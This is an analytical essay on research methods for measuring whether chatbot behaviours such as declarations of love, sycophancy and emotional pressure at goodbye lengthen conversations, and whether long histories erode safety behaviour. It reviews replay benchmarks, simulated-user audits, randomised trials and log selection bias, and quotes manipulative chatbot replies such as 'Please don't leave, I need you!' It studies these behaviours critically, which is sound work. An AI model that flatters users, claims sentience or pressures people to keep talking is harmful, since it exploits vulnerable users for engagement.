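Tribbia, who works at Google, proposes a way to study an update that reaches everyone on the same day. A new version may be much better at coding and only a little better at fiction. Two people on the same version then experience different improvements, depending on what they use it for:

exposure of user i = Σ over tasks (i's earlier share of that task × the version's quality at that task)

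Economists call this a shift-share design because it multiplies a shift common to everyone by shares that differ from person to person. The analyst subtracts the average exposure among users of each version, which removes anything that affected all those users equally, such as a marketing campaign. The shares come from the weeks before the update, so people who take up a task because the chatbot got better at it don't distort the shares.

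To study declarations of love, an analyst could replace the quality scores with the rate of declarations in each kind of conversation. If an update raised that rate from 2 to 10 per cent in roleplay and left it at zero in coding, the analyst would test whether habitual roleplayers' conversations lengthened more than programmers' did.

Tribbia tested the method on 100,000 simulated users over 26 weeks and three versions, where the true effect of quality on whether people were active was known. The estimates recovered 81 to 88 per cent of that effect. They fell short because a few weeks of use are a noisy measure of someone's habits. Recovery dropped to 78.5 per cent with three weeks of earlier use instead of seven, and to 62 per cent with current habits instead of earlier ones.

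Dividing by a measure of how stable the habits were brought the estimate to 1.017, against a true value of 1. But the same correction moved the estimate for session duration from 0.396 to 0.459, further from the true value of 0.400. Session duration is the closest of these outcomes to conversation length, so analysts studying length should not apply the correction automatically.

The estimate depends on task habits being unconfounded, meaning that among people with the same recorded characteristics and past level of use, habits are unrelated to how their use would have changed anyway. Tribbia acknowledges that this would fail if, say, software engineers and creative writers were on different trends for reasons unconnected to quality. The assumption looks fragile for roleplay, because lonely people may be both more drawn to it and more likely to increase their use over a winter. Simulated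 data can show that the method works when the assumption holds, but not that it holds for real roleplayers.

### Changes of safety rules

A narrow safety rule would come closer to satisfying exclusion. If a company blocked declarations of love and changed nothing else, speed, memory and general ability would stay the same. If the rule applied only to users under 18, an analyst could compare people just below and just above that age, a method called regression discontinuity.

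No published log study appears to have used such a rule to estimate the effect of declarations on length. Companies tend to tighten rules after bad publicity, which can itself change how people use the product, and they usually change more than one rule at a time. A filter that removes declarations may also make the surrounding replies less warm.

### Instruments for length

Testing whether long conversations produce harmful behaviour requires something that changes the length of conversations without otherwise affecting the chatbot's replies. A timed break reminder seems ideal. Suppose an app shows one when a session reaches 60 minutes, and 2 per cent of users leave in the minute before it and 7 per cent in the minute after. Little else happens at exactly 60 minutes, so the jump of 5 percentage points is a credible estimate of the reminder's effect on length.

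The reminder is much less useful for measuring how conversation length affects the chatbot. The people who left receive no more replies, so nobody can check whether the chatbot would have declared love to them later. The people who stayed after a reminder are a selected group. An analyst could count declarations per session instead, but shorter sessions contain fewer declarations simply because they contain fewer replies.

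Slow replies have the same limitation. They are otherwise a promising instrument, because the model has no information about how long the user waited, and WildChat includes the time of each reply to the second. *Worth the Wait?* used such delays to study whether people continue, but did not examine what the chatbot wrote later. The public WildChat release also leaves out conversations flagged as toxic, which may remove some of the harmful behaviour.

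A message cap is more informative if people continue in a new chat when they reach it. In February 2023, Microsoft limited its Bing chatbot to 5 turns per session and 50 per day. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* explained that "very long chat sessions can confuse the underlying chat model". Someone could still talk for 20 turns, but the chatbot would start afresh every five.

Comparing the same reply of the day before and after the cap was introduced separates the effect of the conversation's history from that of how long the user has been talking. Suppose that the conversation preceding each user's twentieth reply of the day averaged 12 turns before the cap was introduced and 3 turns afterwards, and that the share of these replies with a declaration fell from 1.5 to 0.6 per cent. The Wald ratio is 0.9 percentage points divided by 9 turns, or 0.1 percentage points for each turn of history.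 The user has been talking for just as long in both cases, so tiredness or growing involvement is a less likely explanation.

The Bing cap remains a possible instrument, though a flawed one, and apparently no one has used it. Microsoft introduced it because of how the chatbot behaved in long sessions, so its timing was not independent of the outcome. Other changes followed quickly, and five days later Search Engine Land reported a new choice of tones, from "precise" to a chattier "creative". The cap also affected few people, since Microsoft said the vast majority found their answers within 5 turns, and those who kept opening new sessions may have been unusually determined.

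Outages cut conversations short regardless of what the chatbot has just written, but they may be more common at busy hours, when the mix of users is different. *Characterizing and Improving the Reliability of Broadband Internet Access* (2017) treated spontaneous connection problems as natural experiments and measured how much they reduced people's data use.

The nearest equivalent for chatbots is Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found a sizeable but short-lived fall in users' output, and attributed the recovery to people bypassing the ban. *Beyond Code* (2025) explains why such evasion makes the estimated effect too small. If a ban would reduce each user's output by 10 units but 40 per cent of users evade it, the average loss appears to be 6. Both studies measured the effect of losing access to ChatGPT, and neither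 looked at what happens inside a conversation.

A partial outage could be more useful, and it could help test the opposite direction, whether harmful behaviour lengthens conversations. If a company's main model failed for an hour and a backup model answered instead, the failure would be an instrument for the behaviour, much like random routing. The log would have to record which model wrote each reply, and the two models would still differ in ways other than how often they declare love.

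## Does length itself bring the behaviour out?

In their study of the 19 participants' logs, Moore and colleagues suggested that safeguards against romantic messages and sentience claims "may degrade in multi-turn settings". This direction of causation is easier to test than the other, because the outcome is the chatbot's next reply and nobody has to sit through the conversation. With m for the user's latest message and B for a reply that shows the behaviour, the quantity to estimate is:

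effect of the history = P(B | long history, m) − P(B | short history, m)

Unlike a person, a model carries nothing from one run to the next unless the software supplies it, so a researcher can sample replies after both histories as often as the budget allows.

### Replaying real conversations

The main test on real histories is *DelusionEval*, the August 2026 replay of 18 participants' logs. Moore and colleagues used 589 different stretches of conversation, each up to 20 messages long. For each of 16 behaviours, they chose up to 50 stretches that clearly showed it. At every user message in a stretch, the model under test read the original conversation up to that point and wrote a reply, which GPT-5.1 labelled. The researchers never added these replies to the conversation, so every model was tested on the same histories.

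They tested 16 models this way. For three of the behaviours, the table gives the percentage of replies that showed each one, measured on that behaviour's own set of stretches.

| Replies written by | Romantic interest | Claims of sentience | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original chatbots | 90.8 | 81.1 | 28.0 |
| GPT-4o, run again | 50.0 | 45.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 21.1 | 13.9 | 70.0 |
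| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.1 | 27.3 | 47.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.2 | 50.2 | 37.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 71.9 | 66.2 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.7 | 10.9 | 5.7 |

All the models expressed romantic interest less often than the original chatbots had. The second row is a fairer baseline than the first, though, because of how the researchers chose the stretches. Against that baseline, GPT-5.4 is a clear improvement, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20 are worse on both romance and sentience. Newer and larger models weren't reliably better within a family. GPT-4 Turbo, which is older than GPT-4o, expressed romantic interest in 35.2 per cent of its replies, and the small Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 10.7 per cent. One column isn't enough to judge a model by, since Qwen3.5-9B rarely expressed romantic interest but also hardly ever discouraged self-harm.

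### Adding more of the same conversation

Twenty messages is a short history for these logs. In a separate analysis, Moore and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 each stretch of conversation preceded by up to 400 earlier messages from the same conversation. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm was 30.0 per cent with no extra messages and 41.1 per cent with 350.

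The researchers also fitted a regression for each category of behaviour:

chance of the behaviour = α + β₁ × (extra messages / 100) + β₂ × (share of earlier replies with the behaviour / 0.1) + error

The second term is there because a longer history may also contain more bad replies for the model to continue. With that share held fixed, 100 extra messages had these effects:

| Category | Change per 100 extra messages |
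|---|---|
| Relationship, including romantic interest | About +6 percentage points |
| Delusional, including claims of sentience | About +4 |
| Discouraging harm | About −4 |
| Sycophancy | Not distinguishable from zero |
| Facilitating harm | Not distinguishable from zero |

GPT-5.4 showed relationship behaviours in 11.1 per cent of its replies without the extra messages, so a rise of six percentage points is large. This fits reverse causation, in which long conversations produce the behaviour.

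This comparison has a problem, though, because the researchers tested each history length only on stretches that had that many messages before them. The 30.0 per cent matches GPT-5.4's failure rate over all the self-harm stretches, whereas the 41.1 per cent can come only from stretches at least 350 messages into a conversation. Suppose half the stretches come early and draw a bad reply 10 per cent of the time, and half come late and draw one 20 per cent of the time, however much history the model reads. The rate would still rise from 15 per cent with no extra messages to 20 per cent with 350.

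Comparing the same stretches at every depth would fix this. Moore and colleagues ran this check for delusional behaviours and for discouraging violence, but the self-harm figure and the regression would benefit from it too. The samples are also small. The self-harm stretches come from six participants, as do the romantic ones.

The selection of stretches probably biases the result in the opposite direction. The researchers favoured stretches that a reader could follow without the earlier conversation. Earlier messages may matter more in stretches that depend heavily on them, and if so, the analysis understates their effect.

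A bigger difficulty is the content of the extra messages, which come from conversations that real people chose to continue. If a user abandons threads in which the chatbot is distant and returns to the one in which it calls her "my love", her longest thread will be full of affection. Giving a model 350 messages from that thread shows how that history affects the model, but not how 350 messages about spreadsheets would affect it, because the user's choices have already shaped the text.

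GPT-5.4 was also reading replies that mostly came from GPT-4o, and Moore and colleagues warn that a model might never reach such a point in a conversation of its own. They ran the depth analysis only on GPT-5.4, so it doesn't measure how strongly length affected GPT-4o.

### Three things that grow together

At least three things increase together as a real conversation gets longer. The first is the number of tokens the model has to process, which could weaken the influence of its instructions even if the text were meaningless. The second is the accumulated content, such as the user's grief, a private vocabulary or a shared fantasy. The third is the model's own earlier statements, which may make it more likely to reply in a way that is consistent with them.

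The regression in *DelusionEval* only partly separates the effect of length from the effect of what was said. It controls for the share of earlier replies that showed the same behaviour, but that share doesn't count the user's messages, even if she has called the chatbot her husband in 80 of them. So the six points per 100 messages combine the effect of length with the effect of any content the regression doesn't control for.

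Replacing parts of the history with neutral filler of equal length separates the effect of length from the effect of content more cleanly. In this invented example, the same goodnight message follows four different histories.

| History before the goodnight message | Replies that declare love |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| Neutral filler on both sides | 5% |
| The real user messages, with neutral filler for the chatbot's replies | 12% |
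| The full conversation | 20% |

The filler has as many tokens as the conversation it replaces, so length accounts for 1 point of the 16-point rise, the user's messages for 7 and the chatbot's replies for 8. This division can depend on the order of the steps. If keeping the chatbot's real replies and replacing only the user's messages with filler gave 9 per cent, the replies would account for 4 points and the user's messages for 11. A researcher should therefore test both orders and report the range.

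Even then the separation isn't perfect. If a user wrote "I love you too", her reply still shows that the chatbot declared its love, even after filler replaces that message.

No published study appears to have run all these conditions for declarations of love. Several have run some of them for other behaviours.

### What filler does

The best evidence about length alone comes from *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study of sycophancy by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026). They wrote 3,298 messages designed to draw agreement from a model, and counted how often 14 models agreed when they should have corrected or questioned the user. The rate fell slightly when about 32,000 tokens of unrelated analytical text came before the message. It rose when the preceding text was a conversation with an invented person, even if that person wasn't the one supposedly writing the message.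 The largest increase, 7 percentage points, came from a profile of the user placed directly before the message.

So personal content made this behaviour worse, while volume alone did not. However, the analytical text used as filler may not be neutral. If it makes a model's replies more sober, it could hide a small harmful effect of length. Small talk about the weather would be a useful second filler.

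*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of a model's own earlier replies by replacing them with filler. Five models did tasks such as writing code or querying a database, and they performed worse when the instructions were spread over several messages than when they received them all at once. The researchers then replayed each conversation with the same user messages but replaced every earlier reply with "Acknowledged", and the model wrote its final answer again. Across 2,973 conversations, this raised the average score from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1.

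But "Acknowledged" is much shorter than the replies it replaced, so the gain might have come from the shorter history. In 264 conversations, the researchers also repeated the word until it matched the length of each original reply. The short version raised scores by 0.069 and the long version by 0.068. The content of the replies therefore mattered, with no detectable effect from their length. The confidence interval for the difference extends to about 0.04 either way, so length could still have an effect roughly half as large as that of content.

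The match wasn't exact, because Li and colleagues counted words separated by spaces instead of tokens, and a page of "Acknowledged" is unusual input for a model. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026), a study of questions about videos, used a different control. It masked earlier replies so that the model couldn't read them, but kept the remaining text in its original position. It reports that this raised accuracy by between 2.2 and 12.6 points in five models.

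A model's earlier replies don't always harm its performance. In Li and colleagues' experiment, removing them improved performance on tasks that required calls to other software (+0.223) but worsened it on code (−0.133), presumably because earlier drafts are useful when writing code. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, likewise found that earlier replies can be unnecessary or harmful, not that they always are.

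Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 63.7 per cent of them, at least one replacement improved the result. Some of these improvements may have been luck, because each conversation offered about six chances and a failed task sometimes succeeds when a model simply tries again. So they reran 40 conversations with one model, both with and without the edits, and the edits still gave an average gain of 0.085 over the unedited reruns. A reply's distance from the end of the conversation had almost no bearing on how much it mattered.

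These experiments measured whether a model completed a task over a handful of turns, so they can't establish that an early declaration of love leads to later ones. But they show how to test Mehta and colleagues' estimate, from the Stanford logs, that a chatbot's earlier replies strongly influence its later ones. A researcher could keep the user's messages, replace the chatbot's delusional replies with filler of equal length, and measure how often the next reply endorses the delusion.

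Researchers can also hold length roughly constant and change the content. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) compared matched conversations, with and without delusions, in which a user became increasingly distressed. When the user was only distressed, every model's safety failure rate stayed below 6 per cent. With delusions added, some models continued to intervene, but two smaller ones, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, almost never did. The number of turns can't explain the difference between the conversations with delusions and those without.

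### Letting a model play the user

Replay keeps the user's messages fixed, whereas a simulated user can react to the chatbot's replies. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play 30 kinds of user, each combining one of five vulnerabilities, such as psychosis or depression, with one of six aims, such as seeking permission for something risky. Each kind of user talked to nine chatbots three times, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten turns. Another copy of Sonnet 4.5 scored every exchange from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

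The scores rose with the turn number, most steeply for users with mania or psychosis. The researchers sorted the conversations into four types:

- In low-risk conversations, the scores hardly rose at all.
- In gradual escalation, concern built up over the turns.
- In early escalation, it appeared after the first turn and stayed high.
- In recovery, it rose and then fell.

These types are only loosely separated. The researchers chose the number of groups using a measure on which 1 means perfectly separate clusters, and four groups scored 0.323 while three scored 0.305. Even so, we would not expect the recovery type if length simply wore down safeguards.

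The simulated user could end a conversation once the chatbot had failed badly enough, which might have distorted the later turns. To check, Weilnhammer and colleagues took the conversations that had stopped early and continued them to turn ten. The average score for a conversation rose by only 0.23 points, and 83.5 per cent of the conversations stayed the same type.

A harder problem is that the simulated user had instructions to provoke a safety failure, so its eighth message may be more provocative than its second. Scores would then rise with the turn number even for a chatbot that read only the latest message.

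The researchers ran two further experiments that bear on this question. They found the first reply in each conversation that scored at least 7 and had a model rewrite the preceding user message in a calmer form. The chatbot then answered both versions after the same conversation history, and its replies to the calmer one were much less concerning. Much of the harm therefore depended on what the user had just written, not on the length of the conversation.

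The second experiment kept the user's message and replaced the chatbot's bad reply with a safer version. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's scores averaged about 0.4 points lower than in the unedited conversation, and the difference showed no clear sign of fading. This is some of the best evidence that a harmful reply makes later ones worse. However, the simulated user also wrote new messages in response to the safer reply, so part of the improvement may have come from a calmer user rather than from the chatbot reading its own words. Replaying the same user messages in both versions would separate the two effects.

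Fixed scripts avoid the problem of a user who adapts, but they can tie length to severity even more tightly. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) ran fifteen models through the same script once each, over several days, and the delusions in the script grew worse as it went on. If a model failed on the last day, the earlier messages might have caused the failure, or the model might have failed just as badly if the last message had come first. Sending the last message on its own would be an easy way to find out.

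### The same number of turns, different directions

Kirgis and colleagues compared ChatGPT's app with the API in 56 conversations and tracked behaviour turn by turn. In the app, GPT-4o and GPT-5 referred users to outside help about equally often overall, but GPT-4o's referrals peaked at turn 4 and then declined, while GPT-5's increased for most of the conversation. If longer conversations simply weakened safety training, both models' referrals should have declined.

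The interface changed the pattern too. Through the API, GPT-4o reinforced delusions and escalated strongly from the start. In the app it was more cautious at first, but after turn 15 it did both as strongly as through the API. A research assistant who graded the app's replies noted that GPT-4o recommended professional help early on, then "suddenly after around turn 7 it switched". A researcher who tested only the API would have seen a much smaller increase in this behaviour and might have concluded that length hardly mattered.

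These curves are rough because there were only 14 conversations for each combination of model and interface. The two human graders' scores correlated only moderately (0.41). Twenty turns is also much shorter than the conversations that prompted the worry about length.

The simulated users are another reason for caution. Kirgis and colleagues told the model playing the user, Kimi K2, to be "very trusting" and to let the chatbot lead it into delusional thinking, but not to start this itself. Weilnhammer and colleagues' user was trying to make the chatbot fail. Both are reasonable ways to look for weaknesses, but an increase over 20 turns with a user who goes along with everything is weak evidence of what would happen with a user who dismissed the chatbot's claims early on.

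Kimi K2's instructions also included "Do not end the conversation at any point" and required it to restart any conversation that stalled. This guaranteed 20 turns for studying the chatbot, but it means we can't use the simulated user to learn whether the chatbot's behaviour would have kept a real person talking.

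## Does the behaviour keep people talking?

To find out what makes real people stay, researchers need an experiment in which they control what the chatbot writes and people can leave when they like. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied chatbots that respond to a user's goodbye with emotional pressure to stay.

The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In logs from three chatbots, between 11.5 and 23.2 per cent of conversations contained a farewell, and the share was over half among some of the longest. They took this as a sign that more engaged users say goodbye more often. But they searched every message for words such as "bye", so longer conversations also had more chances to contain such a word.

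They then audited six companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the app's chatbot and sent a goodbye, 200 times per app. The abstract calls these "1,200 real farewells", although the user was simulated. PolyBuzz answered the goodbye with emotional pressure 59 per cent of the time, Talkie 57, Replika 31, Character.ai 26.5 and Chai 13.5. Flourish, a wellness app, never did. The paper's overall figure of 37.4 per cent excludes Flourish, and including it gives 31.2 per cent. Because these conversations were so short, their length can't have caused the pressure.

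### What happened after the goodbye

In the main experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, which ran on GPT-4. Each then sent one of three prewritten goodbyes and received one of six replies, chosen at random. Participants could leave at once or keep talking for up to ten more minutes. They earned a small bonus for the extra time but didn't know this in advance.

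The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment, in which 1,137 people read a goodbye and a reply from an imaginary app and rated whether they would stop using it. The plain farewell in that experiment had slightly different wording.

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Further time (seconds) | Further messages from the user | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
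| Plain farewell | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm, as in roleplay | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving so soon | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

All five kinds of pressure increased time, messages and words compared with the plain farewell. Because the replies were assigned at random, loneliness and topic can't explain the difference, so here the behaviour did keep people talking. The abstract's "up to 14×" refers to messages after the most effective reply, while time rose about sixfold.

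Of the five replies, the plea is the closest to a declaration of love. It read "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" It added 26 seconds and 0.7 messages on average, the smallest effect of the five, and raised people's stated intention to stop using the app from 46 to 70. The same message might lengthen the current conversation but make people less likely to return, so it matters whether a study measures length or return visits.

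The chatbot keeps people talking most effectively when it says, without expressing affection, that it has one more thing to tell them. They have to write back to find out what it is.

### Curiosity, anger and good manners

Participants also rated how curious, angry, guilty and entertained they had felt just after Jessie's reply. De Freitas and colleagues used these ratings in a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step:

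effect through curiosity = (effect of the reply on curiosity) × (link between curiosity and staying, for people who got the same reply)

Curiosity explained part of the hint's effect on all three measures. Anger explained some of the extra messages and words after every kind of pressure, but none of the extra time, which suggests that angry people wrote a quick complaint and left. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effects.

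Only the first factor in that product, the hint's effect on curiosity, comes from a randomised comparison. A talkative person may be both more curious and more inclined to stay, and people gave their ratings after the conversation, so staying could have affected what they remembered feeling. But the evidence on the first factor is good. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint raised average curiosity after a 15-minute chat from 52 to 68 out of 100 and left enjoyment almost unchanged, at 57 against 58.

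Politeness, which none of the four scales measured, seems to have kept many users talking. The researchers read 250 conversations that continued after the pressure. In 42.8 per cent the user answered politely, in 30.5 per cent out of curiosity and in 14.8 per cent with annoyance or discomfort. Three-quarters of the users repeated that they were leaving, which means that much of the extra conversation was a longer goodbye. After the plea, 54 per cent were polite and only 2 per cent curious.

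The further experiment also varied how long people had talked before the goodbye. The hint worked equally well after 5 minutes and after 15, though a bond that grows over months might still strengthen its effect.

### The flattering update to ChatGPT

In the largest known comparison, OpenAI tested several candidate updates to GPT-4o on some of its users in April 2025. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, quotes four employees as saying that one candidate, called HH internally, stood out because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and flattered people too much. OpenAI released it anyway on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later, after users complained.

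OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) confirms much of this. The company tested the update on a small number of users, looking at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and "usage patterns". It launched the update because the results were positive. The post doesn't say that people returned more often, so the source for that claim is still the employees.

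Neither account says how many people took part, how long the test ran, how much daily return rose or whether conversations became longer. OpenAI also didn't publish how often each version flattered its users. The update changed the use of feedback, memory and newer data at once, so even complete figures would show only their combined effect. They would probably overstate that effect too, because HH performed best among several candidates, and the best result in a noisy comparison is usually partly due to chance.

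The withdrawal isn't a clean comparison either, because OpenAI returned to a version from March that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also described as too sycophantic. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the withdrawn version's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by October the head of ChatGPT was telling staff that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a memo set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year. That fits with flattery having increased use, but he also said the company was facing its strongest competition yet, which could have held down use by itself.

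### A trial whose main finding is a correlation

OpenAI and MIT did publish usage figures from their trial, in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics.

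People spent 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging one. The assignment caused these differences. The comparison between the two voices is more relevant here because speech and text differ in pace. People spent about 36 seconds a day longer with the engaging voice than with the neutral one. The instructions for the engaging voice changed both its expression and what it said, so the trial can't show which change mattered. People averaged 5.12 minutes with personal topics, less than the 6.02 with topics they chose themselves.

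The result that attracted the most attention was that people who used the chatbot more were lonelier at the end of the month, socialised less and depended on it more, even after adjustment for where they had started. Although this result comes from a randomised trial, it is observational, because nobody assigned people to heavy or light use. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result, and adjusting for loneliness on the first day wouldn't remove that effect.

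Adjusting for time also makes the apparent benefits of voice harder to interpret, because voice changed how long people talked. Suppose people who are becoming lonelier talk for longer, and voice adds a minute to everybody's day. Among people who talk for six minutes, the text users will then be the lonelier group, and voice will look protective even if it has no effect on loneliness. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one made people more or less lonely.

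### Less habit-forming than Wordle

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to either talk to Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Four weeks after the study ended, 65 people in each group reported whether they had continued. In the Replika group, 14 had (22 per cent), compared with 40 in the games group (62 per cent).

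This is evidence against the idea that most people who try a companion chatbot form a habit of using it. But popular word games are a demanding comparison because they offer a new puzzle every day, and a product can be less habit-forming than Wordle and still be habit-forming. The trial also compared Replika as a whole with word games, without varying how affectionate Replika was, so it can't show whether a less affectionate version would have kept even fewer people.

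A rare reaction can also easily be absent from a small group. If one user in a hundred would become attached enough to talk for hours every night, a group of 65 would include no such user about half the time (0.99⁶⁵ ≈ 0.52).

### Wanting it more and liking it less

A much larger trial varied the chatbot's warmth directly. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) built five versions of Llama 3.1 70B by adding or subtracting a fixed pattern in its internal calculations. The warmest versions made friendly disclosures, simulated emotion and claimed to have lived experiences, and the coldest avoided all this. This method let the researchers vary warmth by measured amounts, and users could hardly change the model's manner by asking it to. In the trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for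 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a scale from 0 to 100, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. People also felt less understood as the weeks went on, and the relationship-seeking versions improved their mood less. But their sadness when the week's conversations ended increased, mainly in the last week. Averaged over the month, this sadness was about 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. At the end of the study, people's intention to seek AI companionship in future was also about 6 points higher with these versions. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting without liking, a pattern known from addiction research.

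These are feelings and intentions, and because the session times were fixed, the trial didn't measure whether people would have talked for longer. It did give participants one choice about spending extra time. At the end, they learned that the servers would shut down, and they could either say goodbye to their chatbot or finish at once for the same pay. Overall, 44 per cent said goodbye, with no significant average difference between the warmer and colder versions.

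Engagement ratings, attachment and the intention to seek companionship all peaked at a moderate level of warmth and fell at the highest. If declarations of love work similarly, a few might keep people talking while constant ones put them off, and a regression with one coefficient for "romantic message" would miss this. The warmer versions were also more sycophantic, so some of the apparent effect of warmth may be due to sycophancy.

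*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on flattery with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, people read replies about a personal conflict. In the other, they discussed a conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. Those who got sycophantic replies rated themselves about 13 per cent more likely to return with similar questions than those who got replies that disapproved of what the person had done. There was no neutral condition, so some of the difference may come from people avoiding criticism.

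*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) did include a neutral option. After short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, 54.6 per cent of 500 people said they would most like to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the roughly one third expected if they had no preference. But choosing which chatbot to talk to next is different from talking for longer. Many of these experiments couldn't have measured an effect on length. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), for example, randomised how flattering the chatbot was but kept every conversation between two and a half and four minutes.

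### From seconds to months

The sixfold increase after a goodbye is not directly comparable with the ratio that Moore and colleagues found in the logs, where conversations continued more than twice as long after a romantic message. The sixfold increase is relative to a baseline of 16 seconds, while the log regression in effect compares the total lengths of conversations. As a share of total length, the hint lengthened a conversation of about 15 minutes by 9 per cent and the plea lengthened it by 3 per cent. Doubling the conversation's length would take about 35 pleas, each as effective as the first.

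The measured effects on whole products are also modest. In the field experiment described earlier, a relational persona increased total session duration by about 11 per cent. These results don't show that the ratio from the chat logs is wrong, but treating "more than twice as long" as the effect of romantic messages assumes an effect far larger than any these experiments have found on conversation length.

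The experiments might understate what happens to the people in the logs. De Freitas and colleagues stopped every conversation ten minutes after the goodbye, so anyone who would have stayed longer was recorded as staying ten minutes. Their participants had known Jessie for fifteen minutes and were finishing a paid task. Someone who has believed for months that a chatbot loves them might find "I need you" much harder to dismiss. Guingrich and Graziano looked for stronger effects in vulnerable people and found none, but they had only 31 such people in the chatbot group, and they measured effects on relationships rather than how long people talked.

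The experiment could also overstate how much the behaviour keeps people talking. Participants had to send a goodbye when the software told them to, whether or not they wanted to stop. Someone with no particular reason to leave may be easier to delay than someone who has to get up for work.

The experiments also estimate different effects, with the farewell study measuring a message effect and OpenAI's test and the trials by Kirk and by Fang measuring policy effects. It would be a mistake to combine their results, for instance by treating the return visits to HH as confirmation that romantic messages lengthen conversations.

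### Trials that nobody may run

No ethics committee should approve an experiment that assigns some people to months with a chatbot that encourages delusions, though this would be the obvious way to study the severe cases. The harm is foreseeable and possibly permanent, and participants would gain nothing to offset the risk.

The usual safeguards would also fail. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button to report harm and end the session, debriefed them weekly and explained the research to everyone at the end. These measures work for people who can recognise that something is going wrong. Someone who believes that the chatbot is conscious and needs protecting is unlikely to press the button and may not believe the debriefing. Consent requires that participants remain able to withdraw, and a delusion can take away that ability.

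Hill and Valentino-DeVries report OpenAI's estimate that 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If this were the normal rate in a trial and the harmful chatbot doubled it, researchers would need about 34,000 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The trial would then cause signs of psychosis or mania in about 24 people who would otherwise have been well.

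Milder experiments are possible. Cheng and colleagues asked participants to recall relatively low-stakes conflicts, to limit distress. But even brief exposure can be unpleasant. After the farewell experiment, one participant wrote on Reddit that Jessie's reply had reminded them of an ex-girlfriend who threatened suicide.

A better option is to remove the behaviour. If an app already pressures people who say goodbye, its owner could randomly assign each goodbye to get either the usual reply or a plain farewell. Nobody would receive more pressure than the product already applies, and the comparison would estimate the same effect as adding it. If the effect were as large as that of the plea in the experiment, about 110 people in each group would be enough to detect it, provided the researchers measured time from the goodbye. Averaged over all conversations, a 26-second effect would shrink to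 3 seconds if 20 per cent of conversations included a goodbye and 59 per cent of the replies to those goodbyes applied pressure.

The same approach could test declarations of love over months, with real users, no limit on how long they talk, and return visits as a separate outcome. But when Replika removed erotic roleplay, some users reacted with something like grief, so a trial might begin with new users, or reduce the behaviour gradually for people already attached. If a company has good reason to think the behaviour is harmful, it can't leave a comparison group exposed for long. It could instead remove the behaviour for everyone over a few weeks, in random order, and compare users who have lost it with those who still have it.

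## Who is missing from the logs, and how far can the labels be trusted?

Until companies run trials like these, most evidence about severe cases will come from logs that people choose to donate. An invented example shows how strong a correlation these choices can create between harmful chatbot behaviour and conversation length.

Suppose a chatbot has had a million conversations. One in ten is long, one in ten contains a declaration of love, and the two features are unrelated. People donate 0.1 per cent of the conversations with neither feature, 0.2 per cent of those with only one and 4 per cent of those with both.

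| Conversations | In the population | Share donated | Donated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, with a declaration | 10,000 | 4% | 400 |
| Short, with a declaration | 90,000 | 0.2% | 180 |
| Long, without one | 90,000 | 0.2% | 180 |
| Short, without one | 810,000 | 0.1% | 810 |

Among the donated conversations, 69 per cent of those with a declaration are long, compared with 18 per cent of those without. The odds ratio is (400 × 810) / (180 × 180) = 10, whereas in the population it is 1.

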